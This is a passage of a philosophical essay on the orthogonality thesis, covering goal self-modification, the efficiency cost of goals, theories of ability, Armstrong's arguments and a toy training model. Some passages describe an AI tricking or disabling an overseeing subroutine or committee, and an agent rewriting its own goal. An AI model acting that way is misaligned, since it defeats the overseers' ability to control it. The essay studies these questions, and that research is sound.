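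In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this reasoning holds. They imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The agent can type a certain command instead of a move and replace its goal with one that gives every outcome the maximum score. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

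In an example with invented numbers, a paperclip maximiser has ten days to run. Each day it makes 10 paperclips, which scores 0.6 out of 1 under its goal. It can rewrite its goal so that every day scores 1 whatever happens, but it will then make no more paperclips. The names of the three agents come from Everitt and colleagues.

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
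|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the goal it will have at the time | 6 points | 10 points |
| Ignorant | by its present goal, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 100 paperclips | 100 paperclips |
| Realistic | by its present goal, taking into account how the change will affect its actions | 100 paperclips | 0 paperclips |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might rewrite its goal by accident. The realistic agent refuses, as Gandhi does. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, it will only change itself in ways that are harmless by the standard of its original goal. The proof holds for any starting goal, as the thesis requires. But it applies to perfect optimisers that know exactly what each change would do, and no finite machine is like that in a complicated world.

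*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues that rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals, because an agent that drops a goal is no longer trying to achieve it and so doesn't later fail at anything it is trying to do. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic says that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing to leave it unpainted.

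The critic seems right about anyone whose goal is for the wall to be blue, rather than to do whatever she wants at the time. In any case, the thesis requires only that some agents keep their goals, and the paper says in its discussion that its argument does not predict that AIs will change theirs.

A sceptic commenting on Arbital's entry raises the more serious problem that preserving a goal might use up resources an agent needs for thinking. The story of Gandhi suggests that agents will try to preserve their goals, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

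### How efficient does the agent have to be?

Paul Christiano pressed this point in the same comments, asking whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a stupid search program running on an unlimited computer. He argued that it couldn't if the thesis is about physical possibility, because any physical system probably has limited resources. The agent would then have to use those resources well, and he thought it "clearly crazy" to be 99 per cent confident that agents could do so whatever their goals.

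Yudkowsky, who was 99 per cent confident in the thesis, proposed counting it as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, that its relative efficiency must approach 100 per cent as agents become more sophisticated. He added that even if 50 per cent efficiency were enough, he would call the thesis only "very likely".

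He suggested several ways in which it might fail:

- A large mind may contain many processes that tend to multiply for their own sake, and suppressing them may take constant effort. A mind that only wanted to spread its influence could let them multiply.
- Some useful algorithms may naturally optimise what an agent senses. Redirecting them towards the outside world might then use up a constant fraction of its resources.
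- Goals may have to shape even the small details of an agent's thinking, so that a complicated goal takes more work to pursue than a simple one.

These possibilities are speculative, and Christiano thought it more important that "we really don't know what's going on here". In his view, the only robust argument for the thesis is that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, and that argument doesn't address efficiency. Yudkowsky's entry replies that there is no known reason why only some of these ideal agents should have efficient counterparts. But the gap between ideal and physical agents is enormous. The entry reports that, as of early 2017, the latest designs for agents that keep their goals while reasoning about themselves needed computing time that grew roughly as $2^{2^n}$, where $n$ is the size of the statements they considered. For $n = 10$, $2^{2^n}$ has more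 than 300 digits.

The list also shows why Christiano expects failures of the thesis to be bad news. In each case, the easy goals are ones such as spreading one's own influence or obtaining a certain sensory signal. Caring about people's lives would be one of the hard goals, because it is complicated and concerns the outside world. At worst, a powerful AI would be unable to want people to flourish, though it could want its instruments to report that they were flourishing.

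### A goal that costs 5 per cent

Suppose that pursuing a certain goal wastes 5 per cent of an agent's computing power, whatever the agent's size. With 100 units of computing power, this agent thinks as well as one that has 95 units and wastes none. To match an agent that has 100 units and wastes none, it needs $100/0.95 \approx 105.3$ units. If the laws of nature limit every agent to some maximum amount of computing power, the wasteful agent can still reach every level of intelligence except those that an agent with no waste would need more than 95 per cent of the maximum to reach. On Bostrom's graph of intelligence against goals, this leaves a thin empty strip at the top. The thesis then fails Christiano's stricter standard but passes Yudkowsky's, and "more or less any level of intelligence" is still a fair description.

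Overhead that takes up a growing share of the agent's computing power is more damaging. Suppose that a goal wastes nothing in a small agent, but wastes a further 5 per cent of the total each time the agent becomes ten times larger. After ten such enlargements it wastes half of the agent's computing power, and after twenty it wastes all of it. Somewhere before that, extra hardware stops helping, which limits how intelligent an agent with the goal can be and makes some combinations of goal and intelligence impossible. Overhead of a fixed size matters less as the agent grows. A goal definition that takes up a billion bits is a heavy burden for a small machine but a negligible one for a machine with a trillion times as much memory.

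Christiano also estimated what a constant 5 per cent would mean in a race between two projects, where the more productive one takes over the world. Suppose each project's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that the handicapped project wins is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log_2 0.95}{\sqrt 2}\right)\approx \Phi(-0.052)\approx 0.48,$$

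in place of 0.5. He called a loss of this size "regrettable but far from catastrophic". In the same model, a project that was half as efficient as its rival would win about 24 per cent of the time, and one that was a tenth as efficient about 1 per cent. Christiano warned that people easily persuade themselves that an approach is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent.

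### Is orthogonality expensive?

A blog post called *Orthogonality is expensive* argues that making an AI flexible about its goals is very inefficient. It describes an AI with three separate parts: a model of the world, a planner, and a reward function that ranks outcomes. Anyone could replace the reward function without changing the other two parts. But planning every action from scratch takes a great deal of computation, so developers often train systems to go straight from a situation to a good action. This is much faster, but what the system has learned is of little use if the goal changes. A system trained this way may also learn only the facts that matter for its own reward, and may then perform very badly if someone gives it a different one.

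This inefficiency comes from being able to switch between goals, not from having any particular one. The post distinguishes "orthogonality in design", meaning that we can construct an AI for any goal, from "orthogonality at runtime", meaning that a single AI can switch goals while operating, and it addresses only the second. A machine that had specialised in paperclips from the start would avoid the inefficiency. The post therefore doesn't deny that intelligent agents with any given goal are possible, or suggest that most of them would be inefficient. It does suggest that Armstrong's Oracle would be inefficient, since an Oracle has to know about everything that any questioner might care about.

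Jessica Taylor, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, rejecting both the strong form of orthogonality and its opposite, "diagonality", the view that all minds converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent. In her view, some parts of a mind mix beliefs and values, so minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. These mixed parts change as a mind learns, but they do not become the same in every mind.

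Her simplest examples are animals. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have a social animal's values, and one that can't do mathematics won't care about mathematical beauty. These examples show that some goals are impossible for minds of low intelligence, which Bostrom had already allowed for.

A more serious objection applies to the most intelligent minds. We usually describe goals in terms of some theory of what exists, and intelligent minds revise their theories. Taylor compares this to finding that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways, so that your old map fits only if you distort it. The sceptic on Arbital's page mentions the goal of maximising phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. An agent with that goal would eventually learn that there is no phlogiston, and would then have to give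 up, reinterpret its goal or go on wanting something that can't exist. The goal of maximising paperclips is less vulnerable, because no discovery in physics has shown that paperclips don't exist. But a superintelligence might still meet borderline cases that its original goal didn't settle.

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. For example, a walker might think rain and dry weather are equally likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to her if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0 and 8. On average, taking it is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4, so she takes it. A second walker thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain. His averages are about 3.3 and 2.7. They are always two-thirds of hers, so he always makes the same choice as she does. Taylor infers that since greater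 intelligence constrains what a mind believes, it probably constrains what the mind values too. But the equivalence also means that if an agent behaves strangely because of strange beliefs, another could behave in exactly the same way because of sensible beliefs and strange values. The orthogonality thesis requires only that the second agent be possible.

Taylor's main claim is about how values tend to change, and it is compatible with the weak form of the thesis. She writes in the comments that things like paperclip maximisers seem possible and coherent, though she sees some unknowns, such as how the distant parts of a very large one would stay coordinated. She guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is only about 3 degrees, where 90 would be fully orthogonal, while one commenter suggested 60. She admits that it's unclear what question she is answering with her number.

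*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but argues that, as its theories changed, it would have to keep translating between fundamental physics and the rough human idea of a piece of bent wire. This extra work might make it lose to rivals that pursued power directly. The post doesn't estimate how much work the translation would take. If the machine needed only a fixed set of rules for recognising paperclips, the work would become a negligible share of its computation as it grew. If it had to translate every thought, the work could take up a constant fraction of its computation, which would still leave it able to reach almost any level of intelligence. To show that physics rules out a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, someone would have to show that the work of translation grows faster than the machine does. Human experience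 gives little sign of this, since physicists who describe matter in terms of quantum fields can recognise a paperclip as easily as anyone else.

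## Are people able to build a mind with a goal they choose?

An ability relates an agent to an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) therefore counts the power to speak French as an ability, but not the power to understand it, because speaking is something people do and understanding usually isn't. Having a goal isn't an action either. So if "An AI can have any goal" is a claim about ability, the ability must belong to someone other than the AI, most obviously the people who would build it.

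A sentence about what a thing is able to do is often partly about a person it doesn't mention. "This elevator is able to carry 3,000 pounds" seems to credit an elevator with an ability, though elevators can't try to do anything. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, take it to mean that if a normal operator loads the elevator and presses "up", it carries the load. On the practical reading, the orthogonality thesis is also about unmentioned people, the builders. It claims that, for more or less any goal, they are able to make a highly intelligent AI that has it. Whether they are able to depends partly on engineering and partly on what it takes to be able to do something.

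### Would they succeed if they tried?

On a natural view that goes back to David Hume, you are able to do something if you would do it if you tried. You can open your front door, because it would open if you tried, but you can't open the bank's vault, because it wouldn't. Philosophers call this view the conditional analysis. It implies that a laboratory is able to build a superintelligence that wants only paperclips if and only if it would build one if it tried.

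The philosopher Keith Lehrer found a problem with this. In his example, a man has a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. When someone offers him a bowl of them, he would take one if he chose to, but his aversion makes him unable to touch them. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, discuss a similar case, in which a woman called Betty is in a coma. If Betty tried to raise her arm, she would raise it, because she could try only if she were awake, but she is unable to raise it now.

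Engineers may be in Betty's position for some goals. Suppose a goal involves a concept that nobody will form until 2090. Today's engineers would need that concept to try to give an AI the goal. If they had it and tried, they might succeed, but it doesn't follow that they are able to do it today. The same may be true of caring about people, a goal that matters much more to people. If nobody has yet worked out what "caring about people" means in enough detail to aim for it, the fact that engineers would succeed if they knew this doesn't show that they are able to do it now.

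Being unwilling to build something is different from being unable to build it. A laboratory whose staff think a paperclip maximiser would be silly to build may still be able to build one. "Nobody would ever make such a thing" is a prediction about what people will try to do, and it could be true even if the task were easy.

The conditional analysis can also wrongly imply that someone lacks an ability. Suppose a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. Because she tried and failed, it is false that she would have holed the ball if she had tried, but most people would say that she was able to hole it. Defenders of the analysis often reply by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from the nearest court, with no racquet, has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she is standing on the baseline with a racquet and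 a ball. The golfer, on this reply, had the general ability to hole easy putts but lacked the specific ability to hole that one. Vetter and Jaster point out a drawback: the reply implies that if you try to pick up a coin and it slips, you were not able to pick it up in that situation.

The distinction between general and specific abilities is useful for thinking about AI. If one project produces an AI with the wrong goal, that doesn't show that its engineers lack the general ability to produce one with the right goal. But a team with this general ability could be unable to use it, like the tennis player without a racquet, if it has half the computing power it needs and must finish before a rival does. Whether humanity could ever build a superintelligence with good goals is close to a question about general ability, while whether a certain company can do so by next spring is a question about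 specific ability.

### Darts and cards

Linguists and logicians have mostly treated ability as a restricted kind of possibility. Lewis and Kratzer both take this approach, on which someone is able to do something if she does it in at least one possible world where certain facts hold. The philosopher Anthony Kenny raised two objections in 1975, and both apply to people who build minds.

One objection to treating ability as a kind of possibility concerns luck. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime. Whatever actually happens is possible, so if ability were a kind of possibility, he would have been able to hit it. Kenny denies that he was, since he couldn't do it again. Other philosophers say he had an ability, but only a thin one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. Someone who rolls a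 six with a fair die was able to roll it in the simple sense, but had no control over the result. Either way, a team that produced a superintelligent paperclip maximiser by accident would prove that a mind can have that goal in the logical and nomological senses of "can", but would not show that the team could make another.

Kenny's other objection uses a face-down pack of cards. You can draw a card that is red or black on request, but you can't draw a red card on request, and you can't draw a black one on request either. This would be impossible if being able to do something meant doing it in at least one permitted world. In a permitted world where you draw a card that is red or black, the card is one colour or the other. If it is red, you would be able to draw a red card, and if it is black, you would be able to draw a black one.

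Builders can be in the same situation:

$$\text{Able}\big(\text{make a mind with some goal or other}\big)\;\not\rightarrow\;\exists g\;\text{Able}\big(\text{make a mind with goal } g\big).$$

A team might reliably build intelligent machines, each with some goal, even though it could not produce a single goal on request. So the fact that people can build AI, and that every AI they build has a goal, does not establish whether they can choose that goal.

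Mandelkern and colleagues dispute part of Kenny's objection. They think that, on a particular draw, either you can draw a red card or you can draw a black one, though there may be no fact about which. But they agree that this doesn't carry over to general abilities, and being able to choose goals for AIs as required would be a general ability.

One way to keep possible worlds in the theory is to consider all the outcomes that an action leaves open. Willer models an action as a set of possible worlds. Roughly, someone is able to bring about a result if some available action leads to it in every world in the set. Drawing a card leaves both colours open, so it guarantees neither. Imagine a team with two recipes for making an AI:

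| Recipe | Goals the AI may end up with |
|---|---|
| Plain | curing disease, or winning praise |
| Spiced | winning praise, or making paperclips |

The team can't guarantee any of the three goals. Either recipe could produce an AI that wants to win praise, but neither is certain to. The team is able to make an AI that doesn't want paperclips, though, by using the plain recipe. So people can avoid a goal without being able to choose one. That is enough if only a few goals would be disastrous. But if nearly all would be, avoiding them all is about as hard as giving the AI a good one.

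### A hundred buttons

Mandelkern and colleagues try to repair the conditional analysis. They propose that a person $S$ can do $\varphi$ if there is some action that is practically available to her, perhaps quite different from $\varphi$, such that she would do $\varphi$ if she tried to do that action:

$$S \text{ can } \varphi \;\leftrightarrow\; \exists A\in \mathcal{A}_S:\ \text{if } S \text{ tried to do } A,\ S \text{ would do } \varphi .$$

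Here $\mathcal{A}_S$ is the set of actions practically available to $S$. Normally an action belongs to this set if $S$ could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing $\varphi$ or of not doing $\varphi$. This resolves the case of the red sweets, because a man with so strong a phobia could not reasonably decide to take one, so taking one is not practically available to him.

It also helps with a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Lizzie faces 100 buttons, one of which wins a prize. She doesn't know which one, and she may press only once. She can press any of the buttons, and one of them would win, but "Lizzie is able to win the prize" doesn't sound true. The point is clearer if the buttons are in the cockpit of a falling plane, where one turns on the autopilot and the other 99 ignite the fuel. If the crew asked whether anyone could turn on the autopilot and Lizzie answered "I can!",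 they would have good reason to be angry with her.

Yet a bystander who knew the answer could truthfully say, "Lizzie can win. She just has to push the seventh button." Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that "can" has a subjective reading, which depends on what the agent knows, and an objective one, which depends on all the relevant facts. The objective reading still requires skill. They imagine an expert darts player and a small child whose darts are slightly too heavy, though neither knows it. Either of them might hit the bull, but only the expert is able to, since he just has to allow for the weight.

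The two readings differ greatly for software. Suppose that a program for a superintelligent paperclip maximiser exists, is short enough to type, and would run on the engineers' computers. Engineers can press keys in any order, so they can make the series of keystrokes that would produce the machine. On the objective reading, they are therefore able to build it, even if they don't know which program to type. This makes the claim that people can build such a mind hardly stronger than the claim that physics allows one to run on their hardware. Drawing a practical conclusion from "we can build an AI with any goal" requires the subjective reading, on which the builders know what to do.

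Lizzie would be much better off if she could press as many buttons as she liked. The card player could also produce a red card on request if the rules let him look at each card and put it back. Repetition and inspection can turn luck into ability, and builders may be able to use them too. Suppose that each run of some method has a 1 in 100 chance of producing an AI with the goal the team wants. After 300 runs, the chance of at least one success is

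$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95 .$$

But the team also has to recognise when it has succeeded. Suppose its test passes every AI that has the right goal, and wrongly passes 1 in 20 of the rest. If 100 out of 10,000 AIs have the goal, all 100 pass, but so do 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 17 per cent of the 595 that pass have the goal the team wanted. A mind's goal is also harder to check than the colour of a card, because two minds with different final goals may behave alike for as long as the same behaviour serves both goals. And if one bad result would be a catastrophe, as in the cockpit, the team can't safely keep trying.

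Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, object that this repaired analysis leaves the most important abilities unexplained. In their version of the red sweets story, Mari doesn't know about her phobia because her therapist has misled her. She could reasonably decide to take a sweet, so on the subjective reading she should count as able to, but Kearl and Wallace think she can't even try. In their view, the objective reading gives the right answer about Mari, but only if we take for granted that we know which basic actions she can perform. Basic actions are those, such as moving her arm, that she doesn't perform by doing anything else. An account of ability should explain what it is to be able to perform them.

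This is a serious objection to any theory meant to explain ability in terms of something else. Such explanations matter in debates about free will, but Mandelkern and colleagues don't claim to give one. The objection matters little for AI, because nobody doubts that engineers can move their fingers. Mari's case has a closer parallel in AI, since a company may have good reason to believe, wrongly, that its method gives AIs whatever goal the engineers specify. Each of its decisions would be reasonable, but it would still be unable to do what it was confidently trying to do.

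### How often is often enough?

Jaster (2020) argues in *Agents' Abilities* that, roughly, an agent is able to do something if she does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. In one of her examples, an engineer is able to build a super-efficient engine if she succeeds in enough of the possible situations in which she intends to build one. The hopeless darts player fails this test because one hit among thousands of misses is too low a proportion. Betty also fails it if the relevant situations are those in which she is in a coma, because she doesn't intend to do anything in them.

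Jaster distinguishes this rate from a track record, which covers only what has happened. A track record is evidence about the rate, but it can mislead, especially if it is short. Someone who has built ten AIs that only play chess knows something about how often they could give a chess program the goal they intended, but much less about how often they could do so with a superintelligence, because the relevant situations are unlike anything they have tried.

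The context determines how high the success rate has to be and how we score each attempt. We may judge a pianist by her best performance and a fund manager by the average result. Jaster suggests that we sometimes judge an emergency doctor by how few patients die, rather than by how many recover completely. Builders of very powerful AIs are more like the doctor. A method that gives a chess program the intended goal nine times in ten is good, but few people would say that a team is able to build a safe superintelligence if one attempt in ten would end in disaster.

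Two hypothetical laboratories illustrate what the account implies about choosing goals. The table shows how often each one builds a mind with the goal it aimed for.

| Goal the laboratory aims at | Success rate at Northside | Success rate at Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Making paperclips | 2% | 90% |
| Curing disease | 8% | 90% |
| Winning praise | 90% | 90% |

Whatever goal Northside's staff aim for, 90 per cent of their AIs want praise, 8 per cent want to cure disease and 2 per cent want paperclips. If 90 per cent is high enough, Northside is able to build an AI that wants praise, just as Southside is. But only Southside's staff can choose which goal their AI has. Northside's method produces a paperclip maximiser in one of every fifty runs, which is too rarely for its staff to count as able to build one. Value loadability, the claim that some feasible method can give an AI whatever goal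 people choose, requires a method like Southside's.

Northside also exposes a weakness in using the success rate alone. The basketball player Stephen Curry may well miss more than half of his most difficult long shots, yet people correctly say that he can make them. The card player draws a red card half the time but can't draw one at will. Jaster can correctly reply that the required rate is lower for difficult shots, but Curry also seems to differ from the card player in that his aim has a large effect on where the ball goes. A card player who wants red gets red no more often than one who wants black. Willer makes the related point that we put a result down to luck if it didn't come from the agent's understanding of how to achieve it.

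We can measure the effect of aiming by comparing how often builders get a goal when they want it with how often they get it when they want something else:

$$\text{control}(g)=P(\text{result } g \mid \text{aim } g)-P(\text{result } g \mid \text{aim something else}).$$

At Northside this is zero for every goal, including winning praise. If Southside's failures are split evenly between the other two goals, its figure is $0.90-0.05=0.85$ for all three. A builder needs both a high success rate and a high degree of control. Without control, the success rate is high only for goals the method tends to produce anyway, so whether she gets the goal she wanted depends on luck.

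### Armstrong's four arguments

Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely wide range of goals. Human-level here means able to do any task at least as well as an average person. He claims only to have made his conclusion more likely, not to have proved it. He expects that a real team, with its own methods and purposes, will aim for a narrow part of that range.

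Kenny's card example shows why this inference needs support. Being able to build an AI with some goal doesn't make people able to build one with the goal they want. Armstrong offers four ways to get from the first ability to the second.

**Replacing a utility function.** If an AI's utility function is a separate part of its program, builders can swap it for another. A cat has no such part to replace, even though an economist can describe its preferences with a utility function. Builders could give an AI that does have one almost any goal they know how to write down. But people who can build some kind of human-level AI may be unable to build one with this design, which is the problem of the cards again. Armstrong's remaining arguments don't rely on such designs.

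**Copying people.** Human goals vary widely. Armstrong's examples include religious saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists and people who used to enjoy public executions. If engineers could make a working digital copy of a human brain, they could build an AI with any goal that some person has. They could then make the goal more extreme, for example by rewarding a copied saint for more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, they might take a charity worker devoted to saving the lives of people she will never see, and replace "saving lives" in her mind with "maximising the number of paperclips".

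Copying would give builders some control, since they could first look for a person with suitable goals, although we know other people's goals imperfectly. But a copy inherits everything the original cares about. A firefighter also wants to see her children and be admired by her friends, so copying her would not produce a mind whose only final goal was putting out fires. Copying also requires the technology to copy brains, which people might never develop even if they built human-level AI in some other way. Armstrong thinks the argument extends to other designs, because human minds are our only real model of general intelligence and human goals are the easiest for us to understand. That makes human-like goals a reasonable guess for early AIs, but it doesn't give builders a way to produce a particular goal.

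**Holding a gun to its head.** People will do almost anything to avoid being shot, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong proposes putting the gunman and the victim in one machine. The victim is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything else. The gunman is a simple subroutine that measures progress towards some goal $G$, and punishes or erases the AI if it makes too little. In a kinder version, the two parts are like an employer and an employee, with an internal reward in place of wages.

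One might object that the frightened part's final goal is survival, not $G$. Armstrong answers by treating the whole combination as the agent. This is partly fair, since a company can pursue profit even if everyone who works for it only wants to be paid. But employees sometimes falsify the accounts, and the combination could fail in a similar way. If the frightened part were much cleverer than the part threatening it, it would have a strong reason to trick or disable that part, and the machine as a whole would then stop pursuing $G$.

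If this method works, though, builders who can reliably produce just one goal, such as self-preservation, can use that goal to obtain many others. They are limited to goals that the subroutine can measure, so Armstrong claims only "any easily measurable goal". A sensor can count the paperclips that leave a factory, but nobody has a sensor for whether people's lives are going well, so this method may be unable to supply the goals that many people would most want to choose.

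**Making new goals from old ones.** Builders could flip a few bits in an existing AI, which would probably make it less intelligent and might change its goal, and then use something like evolution to make it intelligent again. They could build an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans. They could also merge two AIs, with a procedure for negotiating a joint goal. The last two methods give builders some choice of goal if they already have suitable AIs to start from. Flipping bits produces a new goal at random. It supports the claim that people's actions can result in human-level AIs with unusual goals, but builders who got a goal they wanted this way would have got it by luck.

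Armstrong concludes that people could "nearly certainly" build a human-level AI with any goal that humans can understand. That is too strong for a claim about ability. Three of the four arguments depend on something the builders might lack, namely a design with a replaceable goal, the technology to copy brains, or an AI that reliably values its own survival. The fourth mostly depends on already having AIs with known goals, or else on luck. The arguments are largely independent, so one can fail without affecting the others. Together they make it hard to believe that human-level AIs would be limited to a handful of possible goals whatever people did. But they give much less reason to think that the people who first build such an AI will be able to choose its goal.

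### When the AI is more intelligent than its builders

Armstrong thinks that his thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superintelligent AI. People would probably create it through a process such as directed evolution or an AI repeatedly improving itself, and that process might not be able to produce every kind of goal. He calls one possible limit Incompleteness, meaning that there are many kinds of goal that no superintelligence designed by people could have. Convergence is the more extreme view that every such superintelligence would have one of a small set of goals.

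Armstrong argues against Convergence by considering the designers. If they wanted their superintelligence to share their goal $G$ and suspected that its goals would drift towards something else, they would use every trick they knew to prevent this. Convergence requires that they fail for the vast majority of goals, even though a superintelligence with such a goal is possible and they are trying to build one. Armstrong finds this very unlikely. He admits that the argument is weaker against Incompleteness, since it is more plausible that some types of goal are out of reach.

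That designers would try hard is only weak evidence that they would succeed, since people have tried very hard to do many things they were unable to do. Armstrong makes the better point that "superintelligent AIs won't have the goals we want them to have" is no argument for Convergence, because designers who miss their target through accidents and bugs might end up with any of a huge variety of goals. But if the quoted claim is true, people are unable to build a superintelligence with a goal they choose, whether their failures produce many different goals or all produce the same one.

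He also describes several ways of getting a superintelligence to work towards $G$ whatever it wants. A large committee of human-level AIs could check everything it does, though Armstrong accepts that this works only if the superintelligence isn't clever enough to trick the committee. People could also take an AI that loves humanity, promise it a great reward for working towards $G$ for one day, switch it off at the end of the day without giving the reward, and repeat the trick with a new copy. Such tricks might give people some control over what an AI does, but the copy that works for a day still loves humanity, so this isn't a way of building a mind whose final goal is $G$, unless one again counts the whole arrangement as the mind.

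### If only one route works

A reader raised a different worry in reply to Armstrong's post *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012). The only practical way to create a superintelligence might be a method that severely limits which goals it can have, such as evolution, or copying the most intelligent humans into computers and letting them modify themselves. It might also be that every attempt to build a general planner, or an Oracle that answers questions, fails until a superintelligence already exists.

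Nothing in this story conflicts with the logical or nomological reading. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser could be free of contradiction and allowed by physics, and there could be a perfectly good design for one that nobody would find in time. If $R$ is the set of routes that would actually work for the builders, and $G_r$ is the set of goals that route $r$ can produce, then the goals within their reach are at most

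$$\bigcup_{r\in R} G_r ,$$

and the goals they are able to choose may be fewer still. Designs outside $R$ add nothing to this set, however well they would accept any goal.

Armstrong's argument about Oracles is only a partial reply to this worry. It would be odd if a superintelligence could plan well for some purposes and not for others, but even if its skill were perfectly general, people might have no way of producing it except by a process that also fixes what it is used for. Another participant in the discussion noted that a machine which tries out possible actions in a model of the world, and picks the best, achieves very little for each unit of computation. He guessed that with $10^{40}$ operations a second it would still be duller than a cat at many tasks. If he is roughly right, the design whose goal is easiest to replace may also be one that nobody can make intelligent.

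The worry would be less serious if several quite different routes worked, since each might produce goals that the others couldn't, or if the one route that worked had many possible starting points. For example, if that route were copying humans, people could choose whom to copy, although they might not be able to predict what the copy would want after rewriting itself a thousand times.

The restriction might also be temporary. If a superintelligence existed, it could probably design other superintelligences with goals that no human method could produce. But the ability would be the superintelligence's. People could use it only by getting the superintelligence to build what they asked for, and whether it agreed would depend on the goal it already had.

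## What goals can training produce?

Developers build a modern AI by training a neural network, and whatever goals the finished system has come from that training rather than being written into its program line by line. On the training reading, the orthogonality thesis is that for more or less any goal, some run of a given method would produce a highly intelligent system with that goal. Whether this is true depends on what "a given method" includes.

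A neural network consists of a fixed arrangement of calculations, called its architecture, and adjustable numbers called weights. A training program feeds the network examples, scores its output by a formula called the objective, adjusts every weight in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this until the budget of computing time runs out. A number called the random seed determines the random parts of the process, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A training run is therefore defined by an architecture, a set of examples, an objective, a budget and a seed, and changing any of them may change the goal that training produces.

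### Four claims about training

Let $R$ be the range of runs under discussion, and let $T(r)$ be the network that run $r$ produces. Write $H(n,g)$ for "network $n$ is highly intelligent and has the final goal $g$", and $n_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$. "Training can produce an AI with goal $g$" might then mean any of these:

- Existence: some setting of the weights has the goal, $\exists\theta\; H(n_\theta,g)$.
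- Reachability: some run would arrive at such a setting, $\exists r\in R\; H(T(r),g)$.
- Known recipe: there is a particular run that the developers know would do so, $\exists r\in R\; \mathrm{K}\,H(T(r),g)$, where $\mathrm{K}$ means "the developers know that".
- Typicality: most runs would do so, $\Pr_{r\in R}\big(H(T(r),g)\big)>\tfrac12$.

If training typically produces a goal, or if we know a recipe for producing it, then training can produce it. If training can produce a goal, then a mind with that goal can exist. None of these implications holds in reverse. Knowing a recipe also requires knowing which training run would work, as well as that one would. If Lizzie knows that one of her hundred buttons wins the prize, she still needs to know which one to press.

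How typical a goal is depends heavily on the range of training runs considered. A goal might result from most random seeds when the data are fixed, but from hardly any runs when the data vary too.

### One weight and three goals

Imagine a network with a single weight, $w$. (A real one would be far too simple to want anything.) If $w$ is close to 1, the network wants to cure disease. If it is close to −1, the network wants to win praise, and if it is close to 3, it wants to make paperclips. During training, patients praise whoever cures them, so the first two goals lead to the same behaviour and the objective can't tell them apart. It gives the network a penalty of $(w^2-1)^2$, which is 0 at both 1 and −1 but 64 at 3. Each step of training moves the weight downhill:

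$$w \;\leftarrow\; w-0.1\times 4w(w^2-1).$$

A weight that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.65, 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97, and settles at 1. Every start between 0 and 1.5 leads to 1, and every start between −0.5 and 0 leads to −1. If the seed sets the starting weight, with all values from −0.5 to 1.5 equally likely, three-quarters of runs produce the goal of curing disease, a quarter produce the goal of getting praise, and none produce a goal involving paperclips.

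| Goal | Existence | Reachability | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing disease | true | true | true |
| Winning praise | true | true | false |
| Making paperclips | true | false | false |

The developers have a recipe if they can read the starting weight and know that positive weights lead to a desire to cure disease, because they can then choose a suitable seed. If they see only the penalty, they have no recipe and can't even tell which goal a finished network has, since the penalty is 0 for either goal.

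The table holds only for this method. If training is limited to four steps, a run that starts at 0.1 gets no further than 0.37, so some runs that would have produced a doctor produce nothing useful. If the developers changed the penalty to $(w-3)^2$, every seed would lead to paperclips, given enough steps. If the architecture allowed only weights between −2 and 2, no setting would have the paperclip goal, so no objective could produce it.

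### What counts as having a goal

In the example, the goal can be read directly from the weight. Real networks have no known translation from weights to goals, so researchers have to infer goals from behaviour or from activity inside the network.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a behavioural definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices well by supposing that it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze is directed at cheese, and one that wanders at random is not. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if the cheese is removed, every route is equally good, so wandering at random fits the goal as well as any other behaviour. They also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry,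 since these goals all predict the same path through the maze.

The claim that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively seems too strong. When a mouse goes to a piece of cheese, an experimenter can test what it wants by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse beforehand, and each test rules out some descriptions of its goal. But no finite set of tests can narrow the descriptions down to one, and final goals are especially hard to isolate because different ones can lead to the same behaviour.

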